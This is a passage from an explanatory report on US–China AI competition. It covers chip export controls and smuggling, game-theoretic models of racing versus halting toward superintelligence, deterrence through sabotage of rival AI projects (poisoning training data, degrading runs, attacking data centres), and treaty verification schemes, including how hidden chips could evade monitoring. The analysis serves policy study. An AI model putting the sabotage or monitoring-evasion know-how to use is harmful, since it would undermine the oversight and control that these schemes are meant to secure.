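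Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because they relied on press investigations and other indirect evidence. In 2025, the Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to conclude that about $1 billion worth of Nvidia's chips had reached China in the three months after the H20 restriction. Its reporters found that a rack of eight chips sold for roughly $489,000, which implies some 16,000 chips over those months, or an annual rate of about 65,000.

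A single customer could shift these estimates substantially. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, has reportedly bought more than $4 billion worth of Nvidia's chips, according to Boston 25 News' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chip exports* (2026). At $30,000 each, that is over 130,000 chips, nearly as many as the median estimate for all smuggling in 2024. The Justice Department is investigating whether Megaspeed broke export law. If the chips stayed in data centres outside China, they don't count as smuggled, though Chinese developers may still have used them.

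Huawei's use of TSMC was probably a bigger failure than any of this. American officials told Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than 2 million processor dies that ended up with Huawei. Huawei's leading AI chip uses two dies, so that was enough for about a million chips, before losses in assembly.

Prosecutors have brought some large cases. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, alleging that they had diverted servers to China through a Southeast Asian company that bought about $2.5 billion worth. For comparison, 140,000 chips would cost around $4 billion. Prosecutors can evidently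 reach large networks, but usually a year or more after the chips have left.

The companies can't be expected to fill the gap. The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators* (2026) reports that Huang told the Senate on 3 December that he believed Chinese buyers were obtaining smuggled computers with Nvidia chips. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he conceded that "no company alone can stop smuggling" but maintained that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to anyone it believed was diverting them.

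### A government at odds with itself

BIS can put a foreign company on its Entity List, after which exporters need a licence to supply it. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, found that Commerce had added no companies to the list in more than a year. Their sources said that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had confronted Commerce Secretary Lutnick in the White House Situation Room about why Megaspeed was not on the list, and that Lutnick had resisted because he feared escalating the trade war with China. Commerce denies the exchange took place. But a few days later Bessent complained on CNBC that several departments had wanted Megaspeed listed for months and that "Commerce has the pen".

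The November rule came out of this dispute. When BIS announced the rule, it oddly described its own regulation as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) attributes months of delay to Trump's courtship of Xi Jinping and to advisers who were sceptical of commercial warfare.

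Those advisers had reason to be cautious because China can retaliate. It dominates the supply of rare earths and several other minerals that American manufacturers need. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to any company at least half owned by companies already subject to them. *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (Swanson, 2025) describes how BIS suspended that rule until November 2026 after trade talks. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's Commerce Ministry also threatened countermeasures over the remote access rule, and that the trade truce is due to expire on 10 January 2027. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the same week as the threat.

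While he was there, Trump said that he would let Nvidia sell its Blackwell chips, a generation newer than the H200, to China in "two years or three years", once something better had replaced them. The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future* adds that he expected them to be obsolete in another year. Under this approach, China gets each generation of chips late, and how much the policy achieves depends on the length of the delay, which has varied widely. Trump cleared the H200 about a year and a half after Nvidia began shipping it, whereas Blackwell would be four or five years old by the dates he gave. Neither Chinese companies planning data centres nor American officials trying to forecast China's progress can know which delay to expect.

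### How far behind China is

Estimates of China's lag mostly fall between three and eight months, but they measure different things.

| Who estimated it | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2026 | Best Chinese and best American models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, averaged since 2023 | 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best models that anyone can download and best models of any kind, on the same index | About 3 months |
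| UK AI Security Institute | Performance on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| AI Futures Project | Overall progress of Chinese and American developers | 4 to 8 months |

The figure from Epoch AI, the research group that compiles the index, for downloadable, or "open", models is only a rough guide to China's lag, because some open models are American and some Chinese models are closed. Public scores also omit models that companies haven't released. While Anthropic was holding Mythos back, a comparison of released models would have made China look closer to the frontier than it was. If the United States halted, China may need about a year to draw level. That time differs from all of these lags because a follower loses the chance to copy once it catches up.

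China is further behind in hardware. In May 2025 Epoch AI found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the large AI clusters it could identify, and China had 15%. The dataset covered only 10 to 20% of the world's total, and Chinese owners have good reasons to hide their clusters, so the true shares could be quite different.

Chinese developers say they are short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that chip embargoes were a bigger problem for his company than money. In its report on V3.2, a model from late 2025, DeepSeek attributed gaps in the model's general knowledge to having used less training compute than its rivals. Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a Beijing conference in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a great deal of its compute to research.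 He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at no more than 20%. DeepSeek's admission is specific and unflattering enough to be credible, although a company that trails has an incentive to blame a lack of chips.

### How much of the lag the controls caused

The effect of the export controls is the difference between the present seven-month gap and the gap that would exist if the United States had never restricted chips, which nobody can observe. American companies were ahead before October 2022 and spend far more, so the controls may not account for the whole gap. In February 2025, Alibaba planned to invest 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years, while five large technology companies together spent more than $400 billion in 2025 alone. Alibaba might have planned to spend more if it could have bought the best chips, so the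 controls may have affected this difference in spending too.

Other forces narrow the gap and can hide the effect of the controls. Chinese developers use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic competes with these companies and favours export controls, but distillation is cheap and hard to prevent, so the accusation is broadly plausible. A company that can copy some of what American laboratories used their compute to learn needs less compute of its own. Chinese investment in domestic chips also makes up for some of the lost imports. The gap could therefore stay at seven months even if the controls were slowing China a lot.

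If frontier developers' physical training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, which is close to what Epoch AI has measured, effective compute grows twelvefold a year. A developer with 1/*k* of the leader's compute then trails by roughly 12 × ln *k* / ln 12 months. For the fivefold shortage in Epoch AI's data, that is about 8 months, close to the observed lag.

The last step is to guess how much of the shortage comes from the controls. If China would otherwise have had twice the compute it has now, the controls have delayed it by a little over 3 months. If it would have had three times as much, the delay is about 5 months, and if it would have matched the United States, the full 8. The spending figures make parity unlikely, so 3 to 5 months seems the most reasonable range. The formula leaves out distillation, which would lower the figure, and the experiments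 that Chinese researchers could not run, which would raise it. It also treats a country's total compute as if one developer could use all of it. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

In this model a constant ratio of compute produces a constant lag, so the controls lengthen the lag only if the ratio widens. Chris McGuire, a former US official at the Council on Foreign Relations, expects it to widen. He estimated in December 2025 that Huawei would produce about 5% as much AI computing power as Nvidia that year and 2% in 2027. Huawei lacks access to ASML's best lithography machines, and the memory restrictions of December 2024 limit how many finished processors it can assemble. If the American advantage in compute grew from fivefold to tenfold, China's lag would grow from about 8 months to 11. Chips that Chinese companies bought legally before the thresholds tightened are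 also wearing out and becoming outdated, so the results to date probably understate what consistent controls could do.

Huang argues that the controls are self-defeating because China will build its own industry faster if it cannot buy American chips, and Chinese chipmakers sheltered from competition will grow stronger abroad. He has an obvious interest in the sales, but part of his argument is hard to dispute. The controls gave Chinese companies that had preferred Nvidia a reason to buy from Huawei, and in May 2024 the Chinese government put 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, into the third round of its national chip fund.

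His argument is weaker as a case for selling chips now. China launched that fund in 2014, eight years before the controls, and Beijing restricted purchases of the H200 when Washington offered it. Chinese leaders seem to want self-sufficiency whether or not American chips are available, so selling more of them would add to China's compute now without doing much to weaken its chip industry later. How much that industry matters also depends on when superintelligence arrives. If it arrives around 2030, a Chinese industry that catches up in 2035 is too late to affect the outcome. If it takes until the 2040s, gaining a few months in the 2020s might not be worth facing a competitor that no longer needs American suppliers.

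On either view, the controls have done little to delay the first superintelligence, because they do not restrict the American companies that are in the lead. They may even have brought it slightly closer, because TSMC can make only so many advanced chips, and some of those that Chinese companies could not buy went to American developers instead. But the controls have lengthened the US lead over China, which would give Washington more time if it ever chose to slow American companies down.

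## Why rival governments race, and when they would agree to stop

If Washington used its lead to slow American companies down, China might catch up in about a year. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject in his own name, calls such a slowdown "burning a lead". It can last only as long as the lead does, so a longer halt requires Beijing to stop too. Whether either government would stop depends partly on what it expects the other to do.

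### A game with numbers

Suppose two states each decide whether to race to superintelligence or stop. Winning is worth 100 to a state, losing to the rival 20, and a catastrophe 0. A shared halt is worth 60 to each, since both states keep their independence but go without the technology. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. Any race, even by one state alone, carries a probability *p* of a catastrophe that destroys both.

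| What the two states do | Value to the first state | If *p* is 10% | If *p* is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| It races, the rival stops | 100 × (1 − *p*) | 90 | 50 |
| It stops, the rival races | 20 × (1 − *p*) | 18 | 10 |
| Both race | 60 × (1 − *p*) | 54 | 30 |

At a 10% risk, each government does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing gives it a payoff of 90 instead of 60 if the rival stops, and 54 instead of 18 if the rival races. So both race and get 54 each, although they would each get 60 if both stopped, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

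At 50%, a state that expects its rival to stop does better by stopping too, getting 60 instead of 50. If it expects the rival to race, it still does better by racing, getting 30 instead of 10. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each will chase a hare if he doubts the others.

The incentive to cheat on a shared halt disappears when *p* reaches 40%, because racing alone is then worth the same as the halt: 100 × (1 − *p*) = 60. In general, the threshold is 1 − *H*/*W*, where *H* is the value of a shared halt and *W* is the value of winning. Below the threshold, both states would sign an enforceable halt, but the agreement needs penalties because each would cheat if it could. Above it, neither wants to cheat, so they need only enough confidence that the other will also halt.

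These payoffs are invented, and the threshold depends heavily on them. If winning is worth 150, the threshold rises to 60%, and a state that estimates the risk at below about 29% would rather race than accept even a perfectly enforced halt. If winning is worth 100 but a shared halt is worth 90, the threshold falls to 10%. Leaders who think superintelligence would bring permanent supremacy will therefore run risks that leaders content with the present balance of power would refuse.

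Either way, the thresholds are alarmingly high by the standards of other dangerous technologies. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) write in *Superintelligence Strategy* that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton put the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. They fear that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control rather than fall behind. A leader in this game would be as cautious as Compton only if a shared halt were worth 99.9997 to them, with winning worth 100.

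Carlsmith's own example is slightly more realistic because some danger remains after a halt. He supposes a 50% chance of extinction if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. With the payoffs above, a shared halt is worth 54 and racing alone is worth 50, so this is narrowly a stag hunt. He adds that if a second racer added enough risk, stopping could be the best choice even if the rival races.

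The higher the risk, the less confidence a state also needs that its rival will stop. At *p* = 50%, it should stop only if it thinks the rival is at least 67% likely to stop. That threshold falls to 44% at *p* = 60% and 17% at *p* = 80%. Fear of catastrophe can therefore make up for some lack of trust, and an inspection system that would miss too many violations for a prisoner's dilemma might be good enough for a stag hunt.

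However, both states have to be above the threshold. If Beijing puts the risk at 60% and Washington puts it at 10%, Washington races regardless, and Beijing's best reply is to race too. Carlsmith points out that a player who doesn't believe in the danger may not even want a deal in which everyone slows down. Some politicians now seem to fit this description.

### How competition reduces care

States and companies also choose how carefully to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models this choice for several teams racing to build the first transformative AI, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model. Each team has a capability, meaning its speed if it took no precautions, and chooses how much of that speed to give up for safety. The team with the highest remaining speed wins, and its safety level is the probability that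 it avoids disaster. "Enmity" measures how bad a rival's victory is compared with a disaster, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the two are equally bad.

When every team knows the others' capabilities, a leader that is too careful will be overtaken by a second team willing to take a bigger risk. The leader's highest chance of avoiding disaster without being overtaken is its lead divided by the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3, that chance is 30% at full enmity (1) and 60% at an enmity of 0.5.

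More teams raise the risk of disaster because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, the leader's average lead among *n* teams is 1/(*n* + 1). At full enmity, the average chance of disaster is then 67% with two teams and 83% with five. These percentages depend on the model's scale and aren't forecasts, but it is plausible that risk rises with the number of teams. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a related result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who found that dividing a fixed total of industry resources among more competitors shifted those resources towards speed.

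Armstrong and his co-authors also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. This finding is an argument against transparency only if each team chooses just once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment and respond to each other. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible.

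Suppose a firm's progress raises its own profits at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β. If the effective disaster rate is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a permanent joint slowdown. Above (1 − *g*)α, they can, and racing regardless of the rival is no longer stable. Between these cutoffs, either outcome is possible. With *g* = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

Fudenberg and Koh work through a case where the danger is 0.9, close to the upper cutoff, and both firms would gain from slowing down together. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced. So unilateral restraint can fail even when joint restraint would benefit both firms. Perhaps surprisingly, faster safety research helps. With a constant disaster rate, raising *g* to 0.9 lowers the cutoffs to 0.1 and 0.2, because a firm gains less by running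 ahead of safety research when that research is moving fast.

In this model, secrecy makes a slowdown harder to sustain when the risk is moderate. A firm that races unseen gains a lead of (1 − *g*) times the period of concealment, where *g* is the safe pace of development as a fraction of full speed. If the safe pace is half of full speed, four months of concealment, as long as Anthropic held Mythos back, would give a firm a lead worth two months of full-speed progress. The two models are compatible because they concern different kinds of information. Learning that a rival is close behind encourages a leader to cut corners, whereas seeing that the rival has slowed down lets both sustain the slowdown.

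Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China, although they model companies that care only about profit. Governments would lose more than profit in a disaster, which should make restraint easier, but they may also have more to gain from winning.

The incentive to race also depends on who would suffer in a disaster. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a game in which two players develop either safely or unsafely. When the maximum risk of disaster is below about 52%, only mutual unsafe play is stable. Between 52% and 92% both safe and unsafe play are stable, and above 92% only safe play is. Safe play wins out at the highest risks because the risk falls on the unsafe player, so a careful player is not harmed by the other's accident. A catastrophe caused by superintelligence would harm everyone, including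 careful states. In the two-state game above, a state that expects its rival to race therefore has a reason to race at any risk short of certainty.

### The Manhattan Trap

People who want the United States to race to build superintelligence usually argue that whoever builds it first will dominate militarily, and that China will try to build it if the United States doesn't. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts both claims for the sake of argument and concludes that they would make racing self-defeating.

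Their first argument is that if superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, that power would have good reason to attack the project before it finished. The United States could avoid an attack only if its rivals didn't see what was at stake, if it kept the project secret, or if the rivals thought they could win themselves. The first possibility contradicts the reason for racing, since rivals who don't see the stakes won't compete. Secrecy is unlikely for a project that needs enormous data centres. If rivals think they could win, the race is close, and the United States doesn't have enough of a lead to take extra time for safety.

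They also argue that the first builder could gain a decisive advantage only if its AI improved very quickly, before anyone else could catch up. Engineers would then have the least time to test and correct the system, and one able to defeat the world's armies would be the worst to lose control of. Even if the superintelligence stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their own country, so racing to build it is a poor way to defend democracy.

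Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. Their own example shows that this conclusion depends on how governments judge the risks. In the example, the US government sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it will race. It will stop only if something lowers the 20%, such as a treaty it can verify.

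It is uncertain whether superintelligence would give a government a decisive advantage over its rivals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. Others expect spies to wipe out any lead. If they are right, the military case for racing weakens, but so does much of the case for fearing a pre-emptive war. Governments might still compete for growth, exports and prestige, as they do in other industries, and the Manhattan Trap argument has little bearing on that competition.

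The premise that leaders are rational and well informed looks even weaker. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while it remains theoretical, which would make them less likely to start a war over it or to guard against it. A leader can also believe in the benefits of superintelligence but doubt its dangers. Katzke and Futerman are right that a sudden leap in capability makes control harder, but a president may trust his engineers to maintain it. Amodei, who knows the technology far better than any president, believes companies can build it safely.

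It is also unclear whether China is racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues find that its public statements and behaviour don't obviously fit a race. They note that much of the lobbying based on the idea of a race comes from American technology companies, which gain from it. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was still calling for measures to speed up American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race. In the two-state game, that lowers the trust a halt depends on.

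If China isn't racing, the United States has less to fear from slowing down. But Chinese leaders who don't expect superintelligence soon would also have little reason to accept foreign inspectors to prevent it. Katzke and Futerman have a strong reply to people who already believe that superintelligence brings world domination, but they have shown less about how governments with mixed or muddled beliefs will behave.

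### How many people have to agree

Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, asks why a halt would be hard to coordinate when so few people make the decisions, although game theory can make it sound like a problem for whole nations. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, have all said that AI poses a huge risk to humanity. They are rich, powerful and very capable, and one of them was on a world champion team at the board game Diplomacy. Grace suspects that if they agreed they wanted to pause, they could persuade the other people they needed and work out how to enforce it. Xi Jinping would also have to agree, but she doubts that anyone has shown that he can't be persuaded.

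Grace's argument usefully counters the idea that nobody is in charge, but even a small group may fail to agree. If each of those five people were 80% likely to agree, independently of the others, all five would agree only about a third of the time. Their decisions aren't really independent, though. In a stag hunt, each person becomes more willing to cooperate as the others commit, which helps Grace's case but also means that one firm refusal can lead the others to back out.

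Companies outside her list, such as Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, also matter. Most of the executives she names depend on investors, boards and staff who joined to build powerful AI, and an executive who stops may lose his job, or lose his best researchers to a company that continues. In the United States, a private agreement among competitors to hold back products could also lead to an antitrust case. Each executive may also think it would be safest for his own company to win.

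Part of what Grace supposed has since happened. Fudenberg and Koh note that Altman, Hassabis and Musk voiced support after Amodei called for pacing the frontier in September 2026, and that 1,386 employees of frontier companies had signed a statement asking the US government to support work on tools for pacing. But Anthropic's six-week delay in November was one company's decision, which suggests that public agreement came more easily than a joint pause.

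A government can help here by making a rule that binds every company in its territory, so that two states have to coordinate instead of a dozen developers. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about domestic regulation for this reason. But presidents and party leaders have political rivals of their own. If an American president signs a halt, the opposition can easily accuse him of letting China catch up, and his successor can abandon the deal. Xi faces no election, but he can't easily tell whether an American promise will survive the next American one.

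Neither leader can observe what the other believes. Suppose both privately put the risk of catastrophe at 60%. In the two-state game they would prefer a halt, yet each will race if he thinks the other is less than 44% likely to stop. Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which can only lower Beijing's estimate of the chance that he would stop, whatever he thinks in private. Direct talks between leaders could be valuable even before they produce any limits, because each government could learn that the other is also frightened.

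### Threats in place of a treaty

Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang don't expect a voluntary moratorium to hold. They argue that armed forces want the capabilities a moratorium would forbid, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of working in secret. They instead propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a state that makes a bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

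Hendrycks and colleagues describe increasingly aggressive actions a government could take against a rival's AI project. It would begin by spying on the project's staff and computers. It could then secretly spoil training data, make chips fail more often or degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. The next steps would be open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, then physical attacks on the same targets, and finally threats against things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think a developer would struggle to protect itself. A data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long to build and cost up to several hundred billion dollars.

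The threat of sabotage by a rival can make stopping the better choice even for a leader who isn't worried about catastrophe. At a 10% risk, racing alone was worth 90 and a shared halt was worth 60. Suppose that a state whose project is wrecked ends up with 40. If the chance of sabotage is above 60%, racing alone is worth less than 60, so the leader does better by agreeing to stop.

A rival making such a threat must be able to tell when to carry it out. Satellite images can reveal missile silos and large data centres, but they can't show whether the chips inside are serving customers or training a new model. Outsiders already struggle to learn what American companies hold back. Detecting a weapon a few months late matters little if it takes years to deploy, but if AI is improving itself quickly, the same delay could make deterrence fail, because the model might be finished, copied and hidden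 before anyone acted.

It is also hard to say what would justify an attack. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but AI research moves gradually from ordinary engineering into recursive self-improvement, which Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion. Beijing could see the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic as a recursion while Washington saw it as ordinary engineering. Unless the two sides agree on the line beforehand, a state may cross it without knowing, or its rival may let a series of small steps pass without responding. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has described what would have to change for the scheme to meet the usual conditions for deterrence. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney concluded in 2025 that mutual sabotage probably wouldn't work.

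Escalation is the most serious problem. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that appears harmless, but they note that Washington did risk nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. The two-state game shows why a leader might take such a risk. At a 10% risk of catastrophe, letting the rival win is worth 18, while wrecking its project restores a shared halt, worth 60. If war is as bad as any other catastrophe, striking has the better expected payoff as long as the chance of war is below 70%. That figure is less precise than it looks because the payoffs are invented, but a threat is only credible here if leaders are prepared to run appalling risks. A covert attack would be less likely to start a war, but the victim might not know why its training run had failed, and so might not be deterred from trying again.

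Such a standoff looks dangerously unstable to Carlsmith, partly because it would end as soon as one side found a good defence. Hendrycks and colleagues don't intend it to last for decades, and they accept that it needs maintenance. They want governments to agree on the escalation ladder in advance, put data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that attackers can spare ordinary AI services. These measures would make up a good part of an arms control agreement, so deterrence is probably more useful as pressure to reach one, or as a penalty for breaking it, than as a replacement for it.

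### Speeding up with allies

Governments often find it easy to speed up development with an ally even when they can't agree with a rival to stop. Losing the race to an ally is much less harmful than losing it to an enemy. In the model of Armstrong and his co-authors, a developer with a lead of 0.1 can maintain a safety level of only 0.1 against a bitter rival, but 0.5 if enmity is 0.2. Allies could therefore also agree to halt more easily, but their halt would do little to restrain the countries outside it.

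An agreement to accelerate together also withstands cheating better than an agreement to halt. If the Netherlands, Taiwan and the United States agree to expand chip production and one of them contributes less than it promised, the others still get more chips than before. They can see the shortfall in the factories, and it delays them without threatening their security. If one party to a halt cheats, it may win the whole race. Allies that accelerate together don't need to trust each other much, and each has companies that profit from the deal, whereas a halt costs those companies money.

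Carlsmith recounts that in 2024 Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies that would use rewards and penalties to bring other countries into a common system for governing AI. Such a coalition could eventually produce a halt if it became strong enough to insist on one. Until then, the Chinese government would see its rivals pooling their chips and money, and would have good reason to conclude that they were racing.

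## How a halt would be checked and enforced

If the United States and China ever agreed to stop, each would want proof that the other had done so. Two groups have worked out in detail how to provide it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), drafts a fifteen-article treaty meant to stop general AI from advancing, for decades if necessary. In *AI 2040: Plan A* (AI Futures Project, July 2026), the two governments pause and then let AI advance slowly under joint supervision. Both designs depend on knowing where the world's AI chips are, but they treat research in opposite ways.

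### The MIRI draft

The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its Executive Council, which could act only when both agreed. A technical body would count chips, review training runs and classify research. In an emergency its director could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Other states would have a strong reason to join, because only members could buy AI chips or own large numbers of them. Taiwan makes most of the chips, but few governments recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound by the rules, just as it already accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

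The draft has four main numerical limits. The last one counts computing power in units of one H100, an Nvidia chip.

| Limit | Rule | Reason for the number |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | No training run may use more | Slightly below models near the frontier in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10²⁴, which leaves a margin for better methods |
| 10²³ FLOP | No further training of a model that predates the agreement may use more | Nobody can recall the many large models already released, but governments can prevent big changes to them |
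| 10²² FLOP | Larger runs need approval in advance | Hobbyists won't reach it by accident, and models of this size have so far seemed harmless |
| 16 H100-equivalents | Larger clusters must sit in registered, monitored sites | These chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many |

The size limit on unregistered clusters is consistent with the limits on training. At half their top speed in low-precision arithmetic, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. They would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so an unregistered cluster could do a small run but could not finish a forbidden one in a practical time. Training the trillion-parameter model from the earlier example would take 120 times the 10²⁴ limit. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses. They would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably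 predict a model's abilities before training it.

For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to show the technical body its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, after checking that it used only methods on an approved list. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

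Each government would have 120 days to find every cluster above the limit, move it to a declared site if necessary, and submit a register of locations, chip types and serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into larger sites and use them remotely. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

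Inside the declared sites, inspectors would use cameras, power readings and network measurements, and would rerun some of the computing work to check that operators had described it truthfully. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Military and intelligence sites could get less intrusive inspections. Governments would probably insist on this, but they could cheat most easily at these sites, and lighter inspections would make cheating there the hardest to detect.

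The Executive Council could order a challenge inspection of a suspected undeclared site. The host country would have to open the site within 24 hours, and no country would face more than 20 such inspections a year. But the Council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory, which seems a serious flaw. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives states no right to refuse a challenge inspection, although no member has ever requested one. Scher and colleagues partly make up for the veto by having both governments gather their own intelligence and by offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

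Limits on compute alone would not stop progress, so the draft also restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose systems, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, and improvements in AI chips and their manufacture. The technical body would decide which of this research may continue under supervision and which is banned. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue freely. The courts have never settled whether an American ban of this kind would violate freedom of speech. Since 1946 the US government has treated private discoveries about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment they are made, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that is constitutional.

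Each country would choose its own penalties for people who broke the research ban, provided they were severe enough to deter. A government accused of a violation would have five days to explain itself. If the Council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions.

Members would not supply AI chips or chipmaking equipment to states that stayed out. If one of those states tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would normally start with sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort they could sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. Members that broke the agreement would face the same measures. This threat is fairly credible against a small country without nuclear weapons, but much less so against the United States or China,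 because other members could put little trust in either country's promise not to retaliate for an attack on its own soil.

A member could leave with 12 months' notice but would have to hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues admit that this requirement goes beyond the withdrawal terms they found in earlier treaties. A superpower that no longer wanted the agreement could refuse to do either.

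### The deal in Plan A

Plan A starts with a similar inventory. According to *Executive summary*, by the blogger hardlyworking1, each country publicly declares its computing infrastructure, and the whole world temporarily stops training new models. Engineers alter the data centres so that existing models can keep running but the chips can do little else.

The alteration works because thousands of chips must constantly exchange model updates during training, whereas chips that serve customers mostly send out text. The AI Futures Project would remove the fast cables that link racks of chips for training, and one could also limit the speed of the remaining connections. At 10 megabytes per second for each rack, sending one full update to a trillion-parameter model would take about 28 hours if each parameter is one byte. An ordinary training run needs many thousands of such exchanges. Researchers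 are developing training methods that require less communication, which would weaken this barrier, though nobody has measured by how much at the largest scale. The MIRI draft would restrict such research for that reason.

After long negotiations, training resumes under "Total Research Transparency". *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* explains that every frontier company must publish its algorithms and provide access to its models. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed some of the scenario's text, adds that both governments raise a ceiling on AI capabilities at the same time and rate. If companies publish their methods, neither side can get far ahead through a secret discovery in a declared laboratory, and outside scientists can check claims about safety. But anyone running a hidden project can use the published methods too. The AI Futures Project accepts this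 because it thinks hidden projects would have few chips, and it also wants measures to slow algorithmic progress.

It estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips from sales records and the size and power use of data centres. The missing 1.5% could still be a lot of computing power. If the world had, for illustration, 20 million H100-equivalents, 1.5% would be 300,000. Working together at half their top speed, they would pass MIRI's 10²⁴ limit in about an hour. But the chips would probably be scattered, since a site of that size is hard to hide, and one training run is a small part of building superintelligence. The project calculates that a hidden programme would take more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Scher and colleagues rightly warn that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than the percentage, so the 98.5% means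 little without an estimate of the total.

The other danger is an open breakout, in which a government expels the inspectors and trains on the chips it has already declared. A site with 100,000 H100s could train the trillion-parameter model in about two weeks. The other side would know immediately but would have to respond within days. Plan A therefore includes "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", in which each country puts data centres where the other could easily destroy them, such as Chinese ones in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. The MIRI draft leaves out such arrangements, though Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let each government permanently disable the other's chips.

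### What inspectors could see

Governments can already find the largest sites. Scher and colleagues say that data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, and think that intelligence services could probably find those with around 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Their limit is 16, well below what they are confident anyone could enforce by searching from outside, so they rely on domestic police, sales records and informants to find smaller sites.

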